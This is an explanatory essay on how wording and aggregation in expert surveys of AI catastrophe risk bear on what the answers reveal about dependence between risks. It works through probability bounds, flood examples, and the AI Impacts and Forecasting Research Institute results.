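# What inconsistent answers in expert AI risk surveys show about dependence between risks

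## The probability terms and the surveys

Since 2016, several research groups have asked AI researchers, forecasters and risk specialists how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The answers vary a great deal with the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites an extreme case from another research team, in which college graduates who had first seen the odds of some rare events gave estimates of the risk from AI nearly a million times lower than other graduates did. The paper's own survey of AI researchers found a smaller but odder gap. The median probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, but the median probability that human inability to control AI would cause such an outcome was 10%, even though this is only one of the ways AI advances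 could cause it.

Some such gaps might show how people think risks are connected. A person who gives 10% to each of two catastrophes, and 12% to at least one of them happening, may believe that the two tend to occur together. But they may also have read the questions differently, or answered each without looking back at the others. Telling these possibilities apart takes a little probability theory.

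### Dependence and total risk

Take two houses, each with a 10% chance of flooding in the next ten years. The joint probability is the probability that both flood. The conditional probability of the second flood, given the first, is the probability of the second on the assumption that the first happens. Writing A and B for the two floods, and P(B | A) for the probability of B given A, one rule connects them:

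P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose first that the houses stand in valleys a thousand miles apart. If we learn that one has flooded, the chance that the other has flooded is still 10%. The floods are independent, so their joint probability is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

If both houses instead stand in one flood plain, news of a flood at the first makes a flood at the second more likely, so the two floods are positively dependent. (If such news made the second flood less likely, the dependence would be negative.) Neither flood causes the other. The river is a shared driver, a condition that raises or lowers several risks together. Suppose the river has a 20% chance of bursting its banks. If it does, each house has a 50% chance of flooding, depending on whether its own sandbags hold. Otherwise, neither house floods. Each house still has a 10% chance of flooding overall, but a flood at the first means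 the river has burst its banks, so the second house's chance rises from 10% to 50%. The joint probability is 10% × 50%, or 5%.

The dependence in this example comes entirely from uncertainty about the river. Someone who already knows that it has burst its banks learns nothing about the second house from a flood at the first, because only the sandbags remain in doubt, and each set holds or fails independently of the other. So a forecaster can treat two risks as linked when no particular future is assumed, but as independent once told which future to assume.

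Total risk is the probability that at least one of the listed events happens. For two events it is the sum of the separate probabilities minus the joint probability, since the sum counts the case of both happening twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

With 10% for each house, the total depends on how the floods relate:

| Relation between the floods | Second floods, given the first | Both flood | At least one floods |
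|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Independent | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Shared river, separate sandbags | 50% | 5% | 15% |
| Always together | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A levee that fails on one bank of a river can relieve the pressure on the other bank, so the "never together" case is less strange than it may look.

With the separate probabilities held fixed, positive dependence lowers the total risk because the floods tend to happen in the same futures, leaving more futures with no flood at all. This does not make the houses safer. The expected number of floods is 0.2 in every row, and an insurer of both houses would much prefer the independent pair to the pair that floods together.

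A set of probabilities is coherent if all of them could be true at once under the rules of probability. Every row of the table is coherent, but answers of 10%, 10% and a total of 25% are incoherent under any assumption about the rivers, because the total can't exceed the sum of the two probabilities, which is 20%.

Dependence in this sense is a feature of one person's beliefs, not a correlation between different people's answers. If a pessimistic forecaster gives 20% to both an AI catastrophe and an engineered pandemic, and an optimistic one gives 1% to both, their answers on the two risks are correlated, but each forecaster may still regard the risks as independent.

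### The surveys and one step-by-step estimate

The longest-running source is AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Its methods *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with the 2024 results still to come. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 738 researchers who answered in the summer of 2022 and the 2,778 who answered in October 2023. In 2023, 15% of the researchers contacted responded.

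AI Impacts randomly gives people different versions of a question to keep the survey short and to test the effect of wording. The 5% and the 10% in the opening example therefore came from separate groups, and no individual contradicted themselves. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large gap between their answers probably comes from the questions rather than from who answered. However, this design doesn't provide any one person's answers to both versions.

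The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute asked specialists in the relevant risks and superforecasters (people selected for an accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments) about nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* puts the number of participants at 169. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe four months of discussion among the participants, with incentives for sharing the best arguments. The college graduates in the opening example instead took part in the same project's separate survey of the public.

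The same institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. The first wave was in the summer of 2025, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, bears most directly on dependence. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes its results. Panelists gave the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause and of one caused by AI. They also gave forecasts for two assumed futures. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The panelists were thus forecasting at two different levels of AI progress, a possible shared cause of the risks. The institute used the same two scenarios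 in its questions about cybercrime and about democracies turning authoritarian.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 separate risks, including cyberattacks, false information and the concentration of power. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds (here three) and may revise their ratings after reading one another's ratings and reasons. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years up to late 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that they adopt practical ones.

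The remaining source is one person's work, not a survey. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke an argument for catastrophe into six successive steps, starting with whether it becomes possible to build the relevant kind of AI system. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite this work when they single out AI systems that act to gain power as key to an argument for extinction-level danger.

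### Medians and means

The answers of hundreds of people to a survey question can be summarized in one number by taking the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. The 60% answer accounts for most of the difference, and changing it to 99% would not affect the median.

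Answers about catastrophe tend to be lopsided in this way, so the choice between mean and median matters. Grace and colleagues report both for their extinction questions. The Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians, and Saeri and colleagues report means. Comparing a median from one survey with a mean from another can show a large gap between two groups who hold the same views.

Medians also make dependence harder to study because the median total can differ from the sum of the medians for each cause. For example, three forecasters might consider two causes of catastrophe that cannot both happen. The first gives them probabilities of 9% and 1%, and the second gives 1% and 9%, so each has a total of 10%. The third gives 1% and 1%, for a total of 2%. Each forecaster's answers are coherent, but the median for each cause is 1% while the median total is 10%, five times the sum of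 the two medians. Someone who saw only the medians might wrongly conclude that the forecasters were inconsistent. The means in this example do add up, at about 3.7% for each cause and 7.3% for the total.

### How two questions can differ

When two questions describe the same event in different words, a difference in the answers is a framing effect. The experiment with college graduates compared answers given as percentages with answers given as odds of "1 in X", but it didn't isolate the effect of the format, because the people who answered in odds had also seen examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts also varies the wording of its timing questions. Half of the respondents receive a fixed number of years and say how likely a milestone is by then, while the other half receive a fixed probability and say how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely.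 Dependence involves at least two events, so a pure framing effect, which concerns only one, is not evidence for or against it.

One question may also cover a whole while the others cover its parts. Replacing one question with several is called decomposition, and it takes two forms. A researcher can split a catastrophe by cause, as Saeri and colleagues do when they ask about 24 risks instead of one. The parts then combine through "or", as in the table of floods, and the result depends on how often the causes occur together. A researcher can also split a catastrophe into successive steps, as Carlsmith does, and these combine through "and". The 10% chance for each house in the flood plain was an estimate of this kind, a 20% chance that the river bursts its banks multiplied by a 50% chance that the sandbags then fail. The second probability has to be conditional on the river bursting its banks.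 A forecaster who instead used the chance of a sandbag failure in an ordinary year would get a much lower answer, even if they multiplied correctly. Decomposition, by cause or by step, is where beliefs about dependence can affect the numbers.

One survey question can also cover part of another even when the survey doesn't list the parts. AI Impacts asked about the chance that AI advances cause extinction at any time. It also asked about extinction through loss of control over AI and extinction within the next hundred years, which are both parts of that broader event.

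Surveys also use similar terms for different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. These differ because humanity could permanently lose all control over its future with billions of people still alive. "Catastrophe" is even less precise. For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, it means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population (currently more than 800 million people) within five years. For Saeri and colleagues, more than one million deaths is enough, as is a financial loss of more than $100 billion with no deaths. Saeri and colleagues' threshold is so much easier to reach that it would be unsurprising for the same person to give it a higher probability on the same day.

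The wording within a single survey can also make it unclear which event a probability refers to. One AI Impacts question is about "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as an example; another is about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and suspects that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes than "disempowerment" does.

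AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asks others the same about every occupation. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time, and any difference in the forecasts would be a framing effect. However, respondents who get the task version are also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, while those who get the occupation version first think through particular jobs such as truck driver and surgeon. Grace and colleagues, who wrote the questions, leave open whether respondents had one event in mind or two.

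## What a gap between answers can and cannot show about dependence

Take again the person who gives 10% to each of two catastrophes and 12% to at least one of them happening. The two parts add up to 20%, which is 8 percentage points more than the total, so it is natural to infer that this person expects the catastrophes to come together. (These numbers are invented, as are all the numbers below that come without a source.) Spelled out, the inference runs as follows:

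1. The person has a probability in mind for each of the parts.
2. The question about the whole and the questions about the parts concern the same events.
3. The answers are coherent.
4. Therefore, the gap between the whole and the parts measures the dependence that the person assumes.

If the three premises hold, the conclusion follows by arithmetic. In surveys about AI, any of them can fail.

### How the premises can fail

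People can answer a survey question without having had a probability in mind beforehand. Saeri and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked their panel about harm to AI systems. Their scale of harm had no entry for AI systems, so they told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, not a judgment of how much the risk matters. *is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that small changes in wording moved the answers to the 2023 AI Impacts survey so much that the experts do not seem to have been thinking carefully. That may be too harsh, since careful respondents could also have changed their answers if they took the reworded questions to be about different events.

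An expert may have a probability for each of two events and still be unable to give one for the event that at least one of them happens. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, use the example of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase", whose probability depends on how the two events affect each other and on any causes they share. If a survey asks for that probability anyway, the expert has to improvise, and the gap between the expert's answers then reflects the improvisation.

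The questions may also concern different events, even when they sound alike. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median estimate of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 10%. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists both figures but warns that they are not directly comparable. Ord's estimate runs to 2120 and covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whereas the tournament asked about a human population below 5,000.

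Overlapping categories can make the probability of at least one catastrophe lower than the sum of the probabilities for each risk. Saeri and colleagues list "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" as separate risks, but they note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The sum would then count a single attack twice. Positive dependence can produce the same shortfall, so the shortfall can't show whether one disaster makes a second, distinct disaster more likely. An incomplete list can instead make the total higher than the sum. Someone who gives 10% to each of two causes and 25% to a catastrophe from any cause is coherent if a third cause accounts for the difference.

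The answers may also be incoherent. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, call human judges "notoriously incoherent" and cite the conjunction fallacy, in which people, including experts, rate "A and B" as more likely than B alone. The unpacking effect is more worrying when comparing a total with its parts. People give more probability to several named causes than to the category that contains them. This pushes the sum of the parts above the total, as positive dependence does, so the unpacking effect is easy to mistake for dependence.

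### How far dependence can move a total

When the premises do hold, the separate probabilities set limits on the total. Picture 1,000 equally likely futures, with the largest single risk striking in 100 of them. At least one catastrophe happens in those 100 futures, so the total can't be lower than 10%. Now count the futures in which each risk strikes and add up the counts. The sum includes every future with a catastrophe, and it includes some of them more than once if catastrophes coincide, so the total can't be higher than the sum. For n risks with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

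max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

The upper limit goes back to George Boole in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet derived the full set of limits in the 1930s. Neither limit can be tightened without some knowledge of how the risks depend on each other. The total equals the probability of the most likely risk if the others occur only in futures where that one does, and it equals the sum of the probabilities if no two risks ever occur together.

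Dependence can change the total of n risks at most n-fold, because n numbers can't add up to more than n times the largest of them. It can change the total that much only if the risks are equal. If one risk has a probability of 10% and four others have 1% each, the total lies between 10% and 14% whatever the dependence, so a forecaster who ignores dependence will be off by at most four percentage points. The limit also rules out dependence as an explanation for very large gaps. Explaining a drop like the nearly million-fold one among college graduates who had seen the odds of rare events would require nearly a million separate causes.

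Assuming independence gives a total close to the top of this range. With a hundred risks of 1% each, the total is 63% if they are independent and 100%, or 1.58 times as much, if no two can occur together. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (2026) gives the classical upper limit on this ratio as e/(e − 1), where e is 2.718…, or roughly 1.58. So a forecaster who wrongly assumes independence can underestimate the total by at most a little over a third, but can overestimate it many times over.

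A few rare risks have almost the same total whether they are independent or mutually exclusive. Five risks of 1% each give a total of 4.9% if they are independent and 5% if they never coincide. Nobody answers a survey that precisely, so a total close to the sum can't show which of the two the respondent had in mind.

### How far dependence can move a chain of steps

The limits are much looser when several things all have to happen. The chain can't be more likely than its least likely step, which gives a ceiling. For the floor, consider how the chain might break. If two steps have a 90% chance each, each fails in 10% of futures, so at least one fails in no more than 20%, and both must succeed in at least 80%. In general:

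max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

With more steps or lower probabilities, the lowest possible joint probability soon reaches zero. Six steps of 70% each have a joint probability of 12% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0% to 70% if they are not.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more dramatic example. They imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and assume that any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if they always coincide. Dependence alone raises the probability by a factor of a billion, since each technique is equally reliable in both cases.

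Positive dependence lowers the total risk when any one of several causes would be enough for a catastrophe, but it raises the risk when a catastrophe requires every safeguard to fail. Dung and Mai examine safeguards and tentatively conclude that many existing techniques would fail under the same conditions.

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional on the earlier steps, so any dependence should already be inside his numbers.

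### Five risks of 10% each

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe: a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, misuse of AI by people seeking world domination, a war to stop a rival from getting the technology first, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. They call these risks independent and argue that having several makes a catastrophe more likely.

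Suppose each of the five risks has a probability of 10%, a figure invented for illustration. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the total risk is about 41%. If they always occur together, the total risk is 10%.

The risks might instead share a driver, such as very fast AI progress, that works like the river in the flood example. Suppose the driver has a 20% chance of occurring, and the risks can happen only if it does, each with a 50% chance. Each risk still has a 10% probability overall. If the driver occurs, the chance of escaping all five risks is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 97%. The overall chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore 20% of 97%, or about 19%.

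| Invented case | Each risk | At least one | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| Shared driver | 10% | 19% | 0.6% |
| Always coincide | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The single-risk numbers are the same in every row. If a survey asked only about the separate risks, someone who believed any one of these cases would give five answers of 10%, and those answers couldn't show which case they believed. The same is true of any list of separate probabilities, because the list is consistent both with the risks being independent and with their overlapping as much as possible. Five events can combine in 32 ways, so it takes 31 numbers to give every combination a probability (the last follows because they add up to 100%), and five separate estimates supply only five. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) makes the general point that the joint distribution, which covers every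 combination, determines the probabilities of single events, but those probabilities usually don't determine the joint distribution.

If the probabilities in a list add up to more than 100%, at least two of the risks must overlap in some futures. That overlap doesn't show whether the risks are positively dependent. Two risks of 60% and 70% must both happen in at least 30% of futures, but they would both happen in 42% if they were independent.

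The shared driver also helps explain why careful people disagree about whether AI risks are independent. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that all five of their risks depend on AI becoming much more capable. They reply that the people they are arguing against already accept that it will, so they assume it too. In the example, this amounts to assuming that the driver is present, in which case the five risks are independent and the total is 97%. A reader who doubts that AI will advance so far should treat the same five risks as positively dependent, even if they agree with everything the paper says about them. The footnote also mentions a possible link in the opposite direction, where evidence that misaligned AI is unlikely to take over might make misuse more likely.

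*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to possible drivers other than the pace of progress, such as shared models and shared infrastructure. These can make several systems fail at once without any of the failures causing another. The paper also notes that dependence doesn't change the expected total loss if losses add up and none is counted twice, just as it didn't change the expected number of floods. A planner who cares only about average damage could therefore work from the list of separate risks, unless two disasters do more harm together than apart.

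### Working back from one person's answers

When one person gives both the total and the parts, and the premises hold, the rule for "or" can be rearranged to find the joint probability of two risks, which is the sum of the parts minus the total. For the person who answered 10% for each risk and 12% for the total, the implied joint probability is 8%. Dividing this by the 10% for the first catastrophe gives an 80% probability of the second if the first happens. Under independence that probability would be 10%, so the answers imply very strong positive dependence.

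Small changes in the total have large effects on this result. If the parts are 10% each, a total of 19% implies independence, 18% doubles the conditional probability to 20%, and 20% implies that the catastrophes never coincide. Someone who believes the risks are independent but rounds 19% to 20% would therefore appear to believe that the catastrophes never coincide. Each percentage point in the total moves the conditional probability by ten points, and if the parts were 1% each, a tenth of a percentage point would have the same effect. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the method can detect strong positive dependence but is of little use for detecting weak dependence, whether positive or negative.

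With more than two risks, the total no longer determines which ones tend to occur together. A total of about 19% for the five 10% risks is consistent with the shared driver, where learning that any one catastrophe has occurred raises the probability of every other to 50%. It is equally consistent with two independent clusters, one of three risks and one of two, where the risks within each cluster always occur together. In that case, learning that one catastrophe has occurred raises the probability of the others in its cluster to 100% and leaves the risks in the other cluster at 10%.

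Asking about every pair would separate these two pictures, but it would not determine the total exactly, because events can be independent in pairs without being independent as a group. For example, when two fair coins are flipped, "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the coins match" are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, derive the highest total possible when every pair is independent. For five risks of 10%, their formula gives 46%, compared with 41% for full independence and 50% with no restriction. The five-point difference from full independence is modest, so answers about pairs would be worth having.

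### Combining the answers of different people

Published surveys rarely show one person's full set of answers. They report a median or mean for each question, sometimes from different groups of respondents, and these summaries can contradict each other even if each respondent's answers are consistent.

Predd and colleagues show how this happens with three imaginary judges who each answer two of three questions. Alice gives 75% to one event and 20% to another. Bob gives 60% to the first event and 40% to both happening. Chris gives zero to the second event and zero to both. Each judge is coherent, but the average for the second event is 10% while the average for both events is 20%, which is impossible. This happens because Bob, who thinks the combination fairly likely, was never asked about the second event alone. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*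 states that averaging requires every expert to be coherent and to answer every question.

Random assignment to large groups, as in the AI Impacts surveys, can replace the second condition. If the respondents are coherent, the groups' mean answers will then be coherent too, apart from chance differences between the groups.

There is no such guarantee for medians, however large the groups. In the earlier example of three forecasters who thought that two causes could never coincide, the median total was five times the sum of the medians. The error can also go the other way. If the first two forecasters still give the causes 9% and 1%, and 1% and 9%, but the third gives 9% to each, the totals are 10%, 10% and 18%. The medians are then 9% for each cause and 10% for the total. These imply an 89% conditional probability of one cause given the other, even though all three forecasters believe that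 the causes never coincide.

Dietrich and List prove that this also applies to methods other than medians. They consider any method that calculates the group's probability for each event only from the individual probabilities for that event, and that gives 100% when everyone does. For a large class of question sets, only weighted averages among these methods always give coherent results. Logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the experts' probabilities, has a related problem. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that, for two causes that can't both happen, adding each expert's probabilities and then pooling the sums gives a different answer from pooling first and then adding. With ordinary averages, the order makes no difference.

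The tournament's own results include a sum of medians. The "biological" row in Hadshar's table gives a 1.8% risk of catastrophe by 2100, but according to a note, nobody was asked for this number. It is the sum of the medians for engineered pathogens (0.8%) and natural pathogens (1%). If both figures had come from one person, dependence could only have lowered the total, and not below 1%. Because they are medians of a group's answers, the median answer to a direct question about biological catastrophe could have been higher than 1.8%.

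Means can also mislead, because they can make disagreement between people look like dependence between risks. If the pessimist, who gives 20% to both an AI catastrophe and an engineered pandemic, and the optimist, who gives 1% to both, each regard the two risks as independent, their totals are 36% and about 2%. The means are 10.5% for each risk and 19% for the total, which imply that one catastrophe raises the probability of the other from 10.5% to about 19%. Neither forecaster believes this, though someone who can't decide which of them to trust should, since a first catastrophe would be a reason to side with the pessimist. Dietrich and List mention the known objection that pooling probabilities event by event can make events dependent even when everyone agrees they are independent. So even coherent means can't show how any individual thinks risks are linked.

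### Sorting the gaps

The limits and the premises together give a rule for sorting gaps between answers. The first step is to check whether the questions ask about the same events, because the numbers can't be compared until that is clear.

| Kind of gap | How to recognize it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from different events | The questions differ in definition, time period or the causes they cover | Ord's 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% |
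| No dependence can explain it | The events match, but the total is below its largest part or above the sum, or a chain is likelier than its least likely step | Two risks of 10% with a total of 25% (invented) |
| Some dependence could explain it | The events match and the answers are within the limits | Two risks of 10% with a total of 12% (invented) |

A median total above the sum of the medians for its parts can occur even if every respondent is consistent, as the three forecasters showed, so it doesn't belong in the middle row without further evidence. A median total below the median for one of its parts does belong there, because if everyone gives the whole at least as high a probability as the part, the median for the whole must be at least as high too. The 5% and 10% from AI Impacts are therefore more troubling than most gaps between medians. If the respondents took loss of control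 to be one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or something similarly bad, neither beliefs about dependence nor the use of medians could explain those two numbers.

A gap in the bottom row is consistent with dependence but doesn't establish it. Someone who considers two risks independent, and would give each about 6% on reflection, would put the total at about 12%. If seeing each risk named on its own raises the separate answers to 10%, this person will answer 10%, 10% and 12%, just as someone who believes in strong dependence would. To tell the two apart, a researcher could ask how likely the second catastrophe is if the first has happened, and check whether the answer is near the 80% that those three figures imply.

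## Differently worded extinction questions in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts described the results of its 2024 round as "coming soon" in October 2025, but they do not seem to have appeared. The creator of Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a prediction-market question about that round, was still waiting for them in March 2026. The figures below therefore show what AI researchers thought roughly a year after the release of ChatGPT, and many of them may have changed their minds since.

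### Three versions of one question

Near the end of the 2023 survey, each researcher got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause this. The control version replaced AI advances with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added that time limit to the general question. The versions were assigned at random, with about half of the respondents getting the general version and a quarter getting each of the others. Respondents could type in any number.

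Nearly all of the 2,778 respondents had already answered a broader question about long-run outcomes. They had to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence") will exist at some point, and then divide 100% among five kinds of outcome for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Year | People | Mean | Median |
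|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2022 | 559 | 14% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2023 | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

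Grace and colleagues call the answers to the extinction questions "mostly consistent". That is fair for the medians, but the means are harder to reconcile.

### A part that is likelier than the whole

Loss of control is only one route to an AI catastrophe, since people could also cause one deliberately with systems that follow their instructions. Yet answers to the control question were higher in both years.

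The gap between the medians could easily be an accident. Different people answered the two questions, and because people like round numbers, a group's median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few members answer differently. The control group was close to such a jump. Depending on the question, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. The 51.4% must be for the control question, the only one with a median of 10%. That is about 340 of 661 people, and if ten of them had written 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

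The means have no such edge, so they make a better test. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, was 23 percentage points for the general question in 2023 and 26 for the control question. From these and the group sizes we can work out the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move it:

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

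The gap between the 2023 means is 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. If researchers gave the two events the same average probability, random assignment would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points, or 1.75 standard errors, which would be weak evidence alone. But the odd result had already appeared before AI Impacts repeated the questions with a much larger group in 2023, so nobody picked it out of the 2023 data after the fact. Pooling the two years gives a gap of about 3.2 standard errors.

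The two groups also differ in their higher answers, so the gap doesn't come only from people hesitating between 5% and 10%. The middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points for the general question and 29 for the control question. Since the lower end of the middle half must lie between zero and the median, at least three-quarters of the general group answered 24% or less, while at least a quarter of the control group answered 29% or more.

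Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the inconsistency, and dependence between the risks can't explain it, because the total probability of a catastrophe can't be lower than the probability of any one route to it. If misuse and the other routes would cause a catastrophe only in futures where people also lose control of AI, they add nothing to the total, but they can't lower it. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer for the total was 3.2 percentage points lower than the mean for loss of control.

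The true inconsistency is probably larger than 3.2 points, because a coherent group would have given the general event some extra probability for the other routes. These researchers didn't think the other routes were negligible, since 73% said elsewhere in the survey that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The result also casts doubt on an argument AI Impacts uses to summarize the survey. The argument is that if one random group gives a median of at least 5% to extinction within 100 years, and another gives at least 5% to extinction by one particular route, then researchers as a whole must put the general risk from AI at 5% or more. This is valid if the respondents are coherent. But the same argument applied to the control question implies a median of at least 10% for the general risk, while the median among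 the 1,321 people who answered the general question was 5%.

Respondents were more consistent when the question added a time limit. Extinction within 100 years is also part of the general event, and its mean was lower, as it should be, by 1.8 points, though this gap is only 1.7 standard errors. So respondents don't seem to have ignored the wording altogether, and something about the phrase "human inability to control" raised their answers.

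Some respondents may have read "inability to control" broadly enough to include a failure to stop other people from misusing AI. The control question would then cover nearly everything the general one does. That could close the gap between the two probabilities, but it couldn't make the control question's probability the higher one.

The phrase "future advanced AI systems" could produce a reversal if it led people to assume that such systems would exist. Their answers would then be conditional probabilities, which can be higher than the overall probability of catastrophe. Someone who gives 19.4% to catastrophe if advanced AI arrives, and 83% to its arrival, should give about 16% to catastrophe through advanced AI, which is close to the general mean. However, AI Impacts explicitly told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence in the outcome question, and that question had the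 lowest mean of all in 2023. Naming a particular cause may also have made catastrophe easier to imagine, which is the unpacking effect again.

### Catastrophe if high-level machine intelligence exists

The researchers gave a mean probability of 9% in the outcome question, where they were told to assume that machines will outdo humans at every task, and 16.2% in the general question, which left AI's abilities open. This looks strange, because most people would expect machines that capable to be more dangerous than AI whose abilities are unspecified.

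These two numbers can be reconciled, at least in principle. Let C be a catastrophe caused by AI and H the existence of high-level machine intelligence at some point. Every catastrophe happens either in a future with H or in one without it:

P(C) = P(H) × P(C | H) + P(not H) × P(C | not H)

If C is 9% likely given H, then the probability that both happen can't be more than 9%. At least 7.2 of the 16.2 percentage points assigned to C must therefore come from futures in which high-level machine intelligence never exists. The same limit applies to the group means, as long as each respondent's answers are coherent. Someone who gave these answers and was 90% sure that such machines will exist someday would have to think an AI catastrophe 81% likely if they never do.

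That could be true, though it sounds absurd. Suppose a weaker AI system helps someone release an engineered virus that ends civilization before anyone builds high-level machine intelligence. Telling a forecaster to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist rules out this future, along with every other in which humanity fails too early to build it. Catastrophe and high-level machine intelligence would then be negatively dependent, and the lower answer would be correct.

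Few researchers probably had this in mind, though, because they would have to expect nearly half of the total risk to come from AI that never reaches high-level machine intelligence. The 2022 answers don't fit this explanation well either. That year the mean was 14% for an extremely bad outcome and 15.7% for the general question, so futures without high-level machine intelligence had to account for only 1.7 points. Between the two surveys, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell by 5 points while the mean for the general question hardly moved. The 2022 mean for the general question comes from only 149 people and could be off by several points, but a belief about how AI catastrophes happen shouldn't have changed so much in a little over a year.

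A simpler possible explanation is the question format. The general question asks for a single number, whereas respondents who divide 100% among five outcomes must take every point they give extinction from another outcome. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives means of 23% for extremely good outcomes, 29% for good ones on balance, 21% for more or less neutral ones and 18% for bad ones on balance, which leaves 9% for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Someone who would answer 20% to the general question might find that too high after assigning percentages to the other four outcomes.

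The categories may also divide the futures differently. The extinction questions count permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, but a respondent who imagines people living comfortably under machine rule might call that future "on balance bad". If 7 of the 18 points in that category belonged to such futures, the means would match. Grace and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite. They note that answers to the outcome question are close to those about extinction, and suggest that most of the probability given to extremely bad outcomes is for extinction or something equally severe. This fits the medians, which are almost all 5%, better than it fits the means.

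Many such differences can build up when one group borrows another's question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% among people about to attend an event at Harvard, three times the mean among AI researchers. It attributes the gap largely to who chose to attend, but also lists an added remark about AI developing "unimpeded", answer ranges to choose from instead of a box for any number, and more than two years of AI progress. The effects of these differences cannot be separated.

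### Checking individual respondents

AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so it should be possible to look for inconsistencies within one person's answers as well as between groups. Nobody answered both the general and the control question, so the data can't show whether any one person would have given the narrower control question a higher probability than the general one. But almost everyone answered the outcome question and one of the extinction questions. Among those who got the general version, a researcher could count how many gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than an extremely bad outcome, and measure the differences.

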